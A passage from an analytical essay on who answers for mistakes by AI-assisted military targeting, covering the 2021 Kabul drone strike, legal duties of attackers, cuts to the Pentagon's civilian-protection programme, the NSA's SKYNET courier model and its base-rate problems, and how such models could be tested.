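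The observers watched the vehicle for about eight hours. Its occupants loaded and unloaded supplies and got out at various places around the city. Late in the afternoon the driver dropped off the last passenger and went to another compound, about three kilometres from the airport. A man approached the vehicle, and the observers took him for a co-conspirator. A missile struck at 4:53 p.m. It killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, including seven children.

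The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties) drew on sworn interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. Those involved believed that the vehicle was an imminent threat. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, traced the error mainly to how they had interpreted the intelligence and the vehicle's movements. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

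Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown". He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike, and left discipline to the chain of command. McKenzie had already said he was "fully responsible". In December the Pentagon announced that it would discipline nobody. The Inquirer's *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes its spokesman, John Kirby, as saying there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability".

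The observers could have given a reason for every step, from the compound to the supplies to the man in the courtyard. The reasons were wrong, and having them may have made everyone more confident. McKenzie said that the people who ordered the strike had reached "reasonable certainty", which is also a kind of score, but one given without an error rate. A reliabilist would therefore say that an army should check how often such judgements are right before it prefers them to a model's.

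However, one terrible mistake does not show how often people make such mistakes, or that software would make fewer. A model that had learned to link the compound with attacks might have flagged the same vehicle. The case also gives the critics some support, because the observers' reasons included specific claims that investigators could check. The investigators could establish that the vehicle carried nothing dangerous and that its driver was no threat. They would have learned only that the model was wrong if all they had was an unexplained score.

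### Whether refusing AI can be irresponsible

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) argue that an army that refuses to use software in military planning bears some responsibility for the human mistakes the software could have prevented. They think the debate has concentrated on machines' weaknesses and on the moment of attack, and has paid too little attention to human weaknesses in the many planning steps before it. Planners fall into groupthink. They also cling to the first information they receive. For example, helicopter crews who are given a list of good battle positions then judge every other position against it. More data and less time make these errors more likely.

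The article suggests uses for AI throughout this process, such as analysing terrain, recognising objects in satellite images, playing through an enemy's possible moves and detecting when a decision-maker is overloaded. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that it "would be irresponsible and unethical" to ignore AI's ability to make up for human limitations and so potentially increase the risks to soldiers and civilians.

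They still want leaders to know what an AI system bases its decisions on, and they acknowledge that a model trained on past human decisions can inherit the biases in those decisions. Their article is a short argument with examples and does not measure whether any of these uses reduces harm. The duty it describes exists only where a system actually improves decisions, and the Airwars study of Somalia found no evidence that early targeting software had reduced civilian harm.

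The argument is easier to accept for some systems than for others. Software that detects people in video might have drawn attention to the child in Kabul. An officer could have checked the warning by looking at the screen, and a false alarm would have caused only a short delay. If such a tool worked, leaving it unused would be hard to defend. The argument is much weaker for a model that adds names to a target list, because its mistakes can kill people and are harder to check.

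### An average and a single man

The main objection to reliabilism is that a reliability figure describes many cases, while accountability concerns one decision. Suppose a model flagged 1,000 people in a test and was right about 900 of them. It was right about 760 of the 800 who lived in the countryside (95%), but only 140 of the 200 who lived in a city (70%). If a commander is considering a strike on a man in the city, 70% is a better guide than the overall 90%. But perhaps the man also drives a taxi, and the test included only five taxi drivers from the city, which is too few to give a useful figure. The more closely a group resembles this man, the fewer test cases it contains, and a group that matched him exactly would contain only him.

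Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. Like Hume's problem of induction, it affects most other evidence a commander might use, so anyone who rejects models because of it would have to reject that evidence too.

Durán responds by limiting the claim of reliability to the conditions that support it. IBM sold a system called Watson for Oncology that recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, although reporters found that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. So a commander who relies on a test record has to say why it applies to this place, this month and this kind of target, and other people can dispute that claim. At the fuel depot, someone could have asked whether the tests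 had included any nights under curfew and learned that they had not.

Even a figure that fits the case can mislead someone who acts on it. Durán discusses a model that correctly predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for others. Their risk was probably lower because doctors had treated them more intensively. A doctor who sent such patients home because of their low scores would take away the care that had kept them safe. Similarly, a road may have a low risk of ambush because soldiers patrol it, and a commander who withdraws the patrols because of the low score may make the road dangerous.

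Another reply, based on the handler proposal, is that someone can answer for the decision to rely on the system in this case. An investigator could ask the handler how the system had failed in training, whether similar conditions were present that day, and what else the handler checked. A careless handler would have trouble answering, while a careful one could give a good account even if the strike was a mistake.

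That account might satisfy a superior deciding whether the handler acted responsibly, but probably not a father asking why the army thought his son was a courier. A commander can give that account only if the army has tested the model in conditions like those of the strike, which is often difficult in a war.

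## The view that organisations, not models, decide who answers

Writers who hold a third view think software cannot take responsibility away from people or states. When nobody answers for a bad strike, they blame the way the armed force arranged its command, pace, staffing and secrecy. Their starting point is that a careful handler can explain why he relied on a model on a particular day, but he probably did not buy it, choose the score at which it puts a man on a list, or decide that he would have two minutes to check each name.

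Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that commanders must verify targets and weigh harm to civilians whatever technology they use, and cannot pass these duties to a machine. They think Israel's Lavender system could, in principle, pass the legal review that states carry out on new weapons. In their view, the problem is how an army uses such a system, especially how many targets the system produces and how fast people then have to work.

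### The duties of an attacker

Anyone who plans or orders an attack has three duties. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objects. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing a time and weapon that spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, says its operations follow all three duties.

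No treaty states how probable it must be that a man is a fighter before he may be attacked. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Since 2023 the Pentagon's manual has required commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. So a threshold of 85 is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself, and whether a strike is lawful depends largely on what else the commander could have checked. If a drone could safely have watched the man for another hour, a strike based on the score alone might breach the duty to take precautions, even if he turned out to be a fighter.

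Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops burned much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction looked unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed real to him. It convicted him on other charges.

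The same standard limits what a commander can blame on a model. If the army had tested the model and found it often wrong in cities, a reasonable commander would have asked for the results. If the army had never tested it, the failure began with whoever sent it into the field untested.

### A wrong score and no crime

Suppose again that a commander kills a salesman whom a model scored as a probable fighter. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a commander who honestly took the salesman for a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian. The crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires the commander to know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive, so it does not cover a commander whose screen showed an empty building. Carelessness is not enough for either crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia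 also accepted recklessness, which might cover a commander who knew the model was often wrong and did not care.

Superiors can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. It therefore does not cover a general who fielded an untested model if the captain who approved the strike made an honest mistake, because the captain committed no crime.

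An officer who thinks only of prosecution has a reason not to find out how often a model errs, because a report of frequent errors would make it harder to plead an honest mistake later. The duty to take precautions does require attackers to check what they feasibly can, but breaching it is not always a crime. National military law fills part of this gap. American service members, for example, can be guilty of dereliction of duty through simple neglect, and a superior can remove an officer without a trial, though neither happened after the Kabul strike of 2021.

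A state is responsible when its armed forces break the law of armed conflict, even if no guilty individual is found and nobody learns which analyst accepted the model's label. It owes reparation for the harm, and it cannot avoid responsibility for its soldiers' attack by blaming a contractor's software. However, an honest mistake may not be a breach. The duty to take precautions covers only what was feasible, and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who made a reasonable mistake has violated the rule of distinction.

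States are also hard to hold to account in practice. Courts in one country rarely hear claims against another over acts of war, and international courts usually need the accused state's consent. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued in the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but did not accept legal liability.

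Official statistics can also obscure a state's part in a strike. The Department of War's report to Congress on civilian casualties covers only those caused by weapons that US forces operated. If an ally bombed a house that American software had picked out, any civilian deaths would not appear in the count.

### Six people and one house

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many officials contributed. The problem can arise with a model. In an invented example, a model recommends striking a house as an armed group's headquarters because three phones linked to the group were there most nights. But the group left a month ago, and the strike kills the family that has since moved in.

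The data supplier, a telephone company, can truthfully say that its records were accurate and correctly dated. The developer can say that it built the model to suggest houses for drones to watch, and that nobody consulted it when officers began using the list for strikes. Assaad and Dorsey describe a similar change in Project Maven, where operators later adapted a video-analysis tool for targeting. They point out that a legal review of the first use may not cover the second.

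The tester tried the model in another city, with records no more than a week old, and found it correct for 88% of the houses it flagged. The tester's report included both the result and the conditions, but it went to the office that bought the software, and the analyst never saw it. Her screen showed the score but not the age of the records. Her job was to confirm that people were using the house, and they were.

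The legal adviser worked from the facts in the file and explicitly made the opinion conditional on them. The attack was lawful if the house was a headquarters with perhaps two civilians inside. The commander then had a checked target, a lawyer's approval and four minutes before the aircraft had to turn back for fuel.

All six are telling the truth. None of them had the job of asking whether the group was still there, although the dates that prompted the question had been in the records from the start. Secrecy would make it harder to notice that no one had this job, because the telephone company may not know what the records are for, and the analyst may lack the clearance to see where they came from.

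Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) asks who would be responsible if a system mistook a hospital for a command centre: the commander, the analyst or the programmer. It objects to placing all the responsibility on the last person to approve the strike, who may have lacked the time or information to challenge a confident recommendation. In the case of the house, punishing the commander would not change the procedure that hid the age of the records.

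Yet some officer approved that procedure, and a superior or a parliamentary committee can ask why it required no check of the dates. That officer can answer for the procedure without having committed a crime. But this works only if the army recorded who designed the procedure and someone outside the team that carried out the strike has the time and authority to investigate.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme

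The US military set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, and dismantled most of it in 2025. The programme followed from a 2022 plan and placed specialists in commands around the world. Fadel and Bowman (2026) report in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the specialists studied who went in and out of a building to establish whether it was, say, a headquarters or a school, estimated how many civilians were nearby, and considered whether a smaller bomb would do. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

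Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the heads of the major commands to choose between cutting 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an investigation by ProPublica, reports that nine commanders chose the mildest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command argued for keeping its full team of 16 and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without it. The Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant and wanted to abolish it.

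By the time the war with Iran began in February 2026, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists and had one. Senators wrote in a letter that the original team had ten members and that the Pentagon had removed specialists from the teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). At the reported pace of the Iran campaign, one specialist working twelve hours a day would have had about two minutes for each target. Analysts and lawyers check targets too, but the specialist's job was to look for what they had missed.

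Other safeguards weakened in the same period. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force, widened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the administration also moved dozens of military lawyers into temporary jobs as immigration judges and special attorneys. These changes left fewer people free to give legal advice, but they do not show that any particular strike lacked it.

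The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the programme had problems before the cuts. Its plan contained 133 actions, but its steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each until December 2024, in the final year. Even then, some entries named only "combatant commands", which meant all of them. Offices entered their own results into the committee's tracking tool, and an official called its data incomplete and inaccurate. The programme was meant to improve accountability for strikes, but it had trouble establishing who was accountable for its own tasks, even though no targeting model was involved.

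The plan directed the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's central military staff, to standardise the words officers use for certainty across operations and intelligence. This might have given some fixed meaning to phrases such as the "reasonable certainty" behind the Kabul strike, but the task was unfinished. The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disputed this.

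It is also unclear who formally decided to dismantle the programme. According to the Spokesman-Review, staff had heard that their policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handled training and procedures, would close. Defense One attributes the cuts to Hegseth, but the inspector general found that Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals as of April 2026. Offices had nevertheless stopped work, lost staff or held back new policies, and one command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

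The centre survived because Congress had required it by law, but with 9 people instead of about 40. The Army stopped paying for a database that would have stored reports of civilian harm from every command in a standard form. Developers had completed three of five planned test versions and were due to deliver the database on 1 October 2025. The centre was relying on it for three of its nine legal duties. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that the law requires. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told The Intercept (2026) that the findings made clear the Pentagon was breaking the law. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying.

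The centre also built an AI assistant while it was losing staff. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) presents the assistant as a way to speed up assessments. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a narrower tool, a prototype that helps staff analyse information about the civilians and civilian buildings in an area during operations. It does not describe the assistant judging whether a strike killed civilians or replacing the people who left. In one exercise, the assistant cut the time a civil affairs team needed to validate such information by 97%, but the report gives no figure for how often the results were right.

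Nobody has shown how many deaths the cuts caused. Central Command's warning was a forecast, and no published study compares similar strikes with and without the specialists. US strikes in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, but the cuts were still under way during that campaign.

The cuts had a clearer effect on the ability to investigate. In May 2026 Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in Iran, only the one about the school in Minab matched a US strike. He may be right, since Israel was bombing Iran too. But outsiders have few ways to check, and two officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre's study of lessons from the Yemen campaign is classified.

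In April 2026 the policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. Hegseth had not approved the proposal by the end of August.

### Whether the software changes the organisation

This view separates the model from the organisation that uses it, but a model can change the organisation. Armies buy targeting software largely because it is fast and needs few people. In the US Army's exercises with Maven, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand. Any of those two thousand might have noticed a mistake, even though most were not there to protect civilians, and an investigator could have questioned them afterwards. Once headquarters expects hundreds of targets a day, an officer who stops to check the age of some phone records delays everyone else.

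Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support software does more than help people decide, contrary to a common assumption. Drawing on reports of Israel's operations since October 2023, they argue that it has become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can leave people with little meaningful part in decisions that have legal consequences. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a wrong output from a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it, but that someone who relies on the system too much may become a "passive approver". The army would then have kept a human in the procedure but lost most of the benefit of having one. Experiments could measure how often this happens.

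Defenders of the organisational view can reply that people still decide how to use the time that software saves. If an assistant cuts ten hours of work to 18 minutes, the army can have the team spend the saved time checking buildings it is unsure about, or it can abolish the team. Hegseth's reported reasons for cutting the civilian-protection staff were unrelated to software. Officials told ProPublica that he considered the programme "woke" and an obstacle to "maximum lethality". Some of the money saved by faster targeting could have paid for more specialists, and all the Pentagon's work on civilian protection cost about $80 million a year before the cuts.

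Armies can also write limits into their procedures. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that operators should be able to say what information a system uses and what it cannot tell apart, such as a fighter with a rifle and a civilian with a shovel. It also proposes that reviews establish how much time a person needs for a real legal assessment. An army that did both might approve fewer targets a day, and its leaders would have to justify the slower pace to the people who bought the software for speed.

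The reply is convincing for ministers and generals, who choose the software, the staffing and the pace together. It is less convincing for a captain on a night shift, who chose none of these but whose name will appear beside the approval. That is a good reason to investigate the people who set up the procedure as well as the captain who followed it.

Better staffing also helps more with some targets than with others. At the house, one extra person with a drone could have seen the family. If the model had instead scored a man's loyalty to an armed group, a team might have watched him for a week and still been unsure. The army would have to decide how much weight to give the score, and its leaders could defend that choice only if they knew how often such scores had been right.

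## Can these models be tested well enough for war?

Anyone who wants commanders to rely on scores they cannot explain has to show that the scores are usually right. The most detailed public record of such an attempt comes from SKYNET, an NSA experiment that scored people in Pakistan from their phone records. Edward Snowden leaked slides about it dated June 2012, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The NSA's own test of the model proved much less than the low error rates suggest.

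### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The NSA was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), analysts began with seven phones that they attributed to known couriers and searched for phones used in similar ways among about 55 million that had been in Pakistan. They used software to calculate 80 features of each phone's movements and calls, and ignored who had called the couriers. The features included how many phone masts each phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people. The Intercept (2015) describes a related presentation that listed frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, overnight trips and visits to airports.

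The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features and flagged the phones closest to the average. At a setting that caught half of the couriers, it also flagged at least 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million in the whole population. They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones with yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow, such as whether a phone made fewer than two calls a day or spent a night in another city. The software picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in the training data. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data, so the software builds hundreds, each from a random selection of phones and features. The forest scores a phone by combining the votes of all these trees, which are too many for a person to follow at once.

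The analysts tested the forest seven times, each time holding back one courier, training it on the other six and on randomly chosen phones, and checking how highly it scored the missing one. They used 100,000 random phones to represent ordinary people and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged, was 0.18% at a setting that missed half of the couriers. The analysts then found more training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these examples cut the rate to 0.008%, but the new forest did slightly worse on another measure, which rewarded ranking a missing courier near the top.

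### From 0.18% to 99,000 people

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% in a population of 55 million means 99,000 innocent people are flagged. The usefulness of such a model depends on the base rate, which is how common couriers are in the population searched. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the model would find 500 of them, and its precision, the share of flagged people who are couriers, would be 500 out of 99,500, or about 0.5%. At the lower false-alarm rate of 0.008%, there would be 4,400 false alarms and the precision would be about 10%, so nine out of ten flagged people would still be innocent. The precision would be very different under other assumptions about the number of couriers.

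| Couriers among 55 million (assumed) | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

The table treats the 50% miss rate as exact, although it came from only seven phones. If the forest caught three of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 10% to 82%, so the model might find between 100 and 820 of 1,000 couriers. At the lower false-alarm rate, its precision could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. That 0.008% rate is also uncertain, because it amounts to eight false alarms among the 100,000 random phones.

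This calculation assumes that the seven were a random sample of couriers, which is unlikely. The NSA already knew about them, so they may have been less careful than the couriers it had not found. If some of them worked together, their phones may have moved in similar ways, which would have made each one easier to find using the others' data.

The assumption that the 100,000 random people were all innocent probably matters less. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the sample would include about two. If the forest flagged them, the test would count those correct flags as errors and make the forest look slightly worse than it was.

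The NSA did not have to act on everyone the forest flagged and could start with the highest scores. Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. But someone under surveillance may not be a courier, and the figure does not show whether any of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers. The slides also do not rule out that some of the 21 came from the reports that supplied the extra training examples, in which case the forest had been trained on those phones.

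### The journalist on the slide

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and reporters who cover armed groups travel and make contacts much as couriers do. He already had a number on a US watch list, so the NSA probably suspected him before the model scored his phone. The presentation contains no evidence that he belonged to either group, and the NSA declined to answer questions.

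Whether Zaidan counts as a success depends on the model's purpose. Al-Qaeda's leaders met him and sent him tapes, so an agency that followed him might have found them. But if the model was supposed to identify members and his denial is true, he was a false alarm. The analysts presented him as a success. If they had added him to the training data as a confirmed courier, the next model trained on that data would have been more likely to flag journalists.

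In 2016 Ars Technica argued that the algorithm may have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". It quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated the charge that the NSA did not appear to have tested the model on new data. That charge is only partly fair, because the analysts did hold back each courier in turn. But they may have used the same random phones for training and testing. If so, the model would raise fewer false alarms in the test than in real use, because a random forest can memorise the phones it trains on. Ball was more measured when he spoke to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative,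 and the validation inadequate. The small number of couriers alone supports that criticism.

The suggestion that SKYNET's mistakes killed people has much less support. No public evidence shows that a score alone led to a strike. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that outsiders do not know what the NSA did with the results or whether it later improved or dropped the model. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such scores were more likely one source among several. An agency also has a reason to keep a courier alive, because he may lead it to his superiors. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he could have meant tracking the phone of a man whom other intelligence had already identified.

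### Why the right answers are scarce

Testing a model requires knowing the right answers, which researchers call ground truth. Intelligence agencies have few of them because they mostly investigate people they already suspect, so they can count some of a model's false alarms but hardly any of its misses. If a model misses a courier, he stays in the records as an ordinary phone user, and a later version trained on those records will learn to classify people like him as innocent.

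The records of people killed can be worse. Suppose a model flags 100 men, of whom 60 are fighters. The army kills them all and counts each as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and only two families manage to. The model's recorded precision is then 98%, when its true precision was 60%. In Somalia, official counts of civilian deaths have been far lower than outside counts. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007 with the US military's count of two. The Nation reported that Amnesty International had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, while US Africa Command insisted that its strikes had killed no civilians.

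Checking has since become harder. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Yet armed forces can correct their counts when required to. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes a review, ordered by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. The report became public more than a year after the campaign, which would be too late to correct a model in use during it.

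Enemies also change their behaviour. Files from bin Laden's house show that in 2010 he warned his followers that someone might be tracking journalists, and Zaidan in particular. If couriers learn that frequent SIM changes attract attention, they can keep the same SIM, and the model may then flag mostly people who switch SIMs to get cheaper calls.

Even without deception, a war can quickly change conditions so that the patterns in a model's training data become unreliable. Researchers call this distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. It also warns that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Armies also cause such shifts themselves.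 An air campaign closes roads, empties towns and cuts off phone masts, so an army's own success may make its model less reliable.

### A vehicle, a courier and an uprising

Object recognition is the easiest of the three main uses to test, because people can label thousands of images and compare the model's answers with theirs. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%. Testers could discover this problem, and engineers could work on it.

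A correct label may still lead to a terrible mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi recounts that a farm worker named Barakat later said he had been riding home in it with two friends. The attack killed his friends and tore off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the detection would still have counted as correct in a test of the model, because there was a vehicle. The mistake would have been treating the vehicle as a threat, which tests of object recognition do not measure.

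Scores for people are much harder to test, because a picture does not show whether someone belongs to an armed group. An agency may find out from a capture, a defector or an informant, but usually late and only for a few people. Those people may also differ from the others who were scored.

Forecasts are in one respect easier to check than scores, because everyone can eventually see whether an attack or uprising happened. But there are few cases to learn from. Probasco and colleagues put the number of past uprisings in the hundreds at most. Acting on a forecast can also hide whether it was right. If a model predicts an attack on a town and the army sends reinforcements, the absence of an attack could mean that the model was wrong or that the reinforcements deterred the enemy.

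A forecast must also be precise enough to be proven wrong. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. They think predictions deserve extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physics, as predictions of a missile's path do. They cite a review that found few military models without such a basis had ever been adequately validated.

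They also suggest changing how a system presents its forecasts. A commander who sees "90% chance of an uprising" may simply accept the number. If the screen instead shows that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, the commander can ask how many cases there were. Nine out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the first is much weaker evidence.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

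When a model is difficult to test directly, researchers can look at what happened after an army began to use it. The Airwars study compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

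Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The rise in the share of harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five would mean about 9 of 64 strikes in the first period and at least 31 of 153 in the second. With so few strikes, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The more serious problem is that the rules for strikes had changed earlier in 2017. In March, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Before then, US forces could generally attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let them kill anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between agencies. The administration also relaxed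 the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without new software.

Other figures suggest that the escalation began before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the previous year. Maven reached Somalia near the end of that first year. About nine months of the study's "before" period fell under the looser rules and the other fifteen under the stricter ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

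A fairer comparison would include only strikes made under the looser rules, before and after December 2017, though the earlier group would be small. Researchers would also need to know which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. Looking only at harm per strike could mislead them, because Maven was meant to find more targets and may have led to some of the extra strikes.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The study still weakens that claim, because a large improvement in accuracy would probably have led to fewer harmful strikes, unless the looser rules offset it. A comparison that accounted for the change in rules could test the claim.

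### What a good test would involve

Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask whether a system has a clearly defined purpose, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its operators understand what it shows them. These questions help a commander spot an unsuitable system, but measuring its error rate takes several kinds of test.

Testers should separate the training and test data by time and place. For example, a model that identifies couriers could be trained on phone records from two provinces up to June, then tested on records from a third province after June. If testers split the records at random, the same weeks, towns and groups of friends appear in both sets, which makes the test too easy. Testers should also avoid dividing people who work together between the two sets.

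The test also needs enough cases. If testers check 59 randomly chosen vehicles that a model has labeled as launchers and find every label correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its launcher labels are wrong in those conditions. To show the same separately for four regions, they would need 236 vehicles and no mistakes. An army could probably find that many vehicles, but the NSA had only seven couriers in total.

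To find out what a model misses, someone has to check cases that it did not flag. With video, analysts can label every vehicle in randomly chosen hours and compare their labels with the model's. Random checks hardly work for something as rare as a courier. If investigators looked closely at 1,000 unflagged people and found no courier, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would be 165,000 people in a population of 55 million. They would also have spied on 1,000 people who were probably innocent. Checking people who scored just below the threshold would be more useful, as would looking up the earlier scores of couriers the agency later caught by other means.

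Testers should also try to fool the model. A team playing the enemy could build decoy launchers, cover real ones with netting, or put a courier's SIM card in a civilian's phone. A real enemy might still find a better trick if the model passes, but if simple tricks fool it, that would be a good reason not to use it for targeting.

An approval should cover only the conditions and purposes included in the tests. For example, an army might approve a model for three months in one province to choose where to send a drone, but not to nominate targets. Limiting approval this way is harder with large language models. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that developers promote as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators will try them on tasks they were never tested on. They want developers and armies to restrict such systems to a defined set of tasks.

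Testing has to continue once the system is in use. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders keep certifying their units' use of it, routinely log how it performs, and change or end its use when conditions change. At the fuel depot under curfew, a rule that suspended the model whenever the number of flagged vehicles doubled would have stopped it on the first night. A retrained model should be tested again as if it were new. Probasco and colleagues also want each unit to have an AI safety officer who records mistakes, and want armed forces to publish some of these records so that others can learn from them.

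### The state of US military testing

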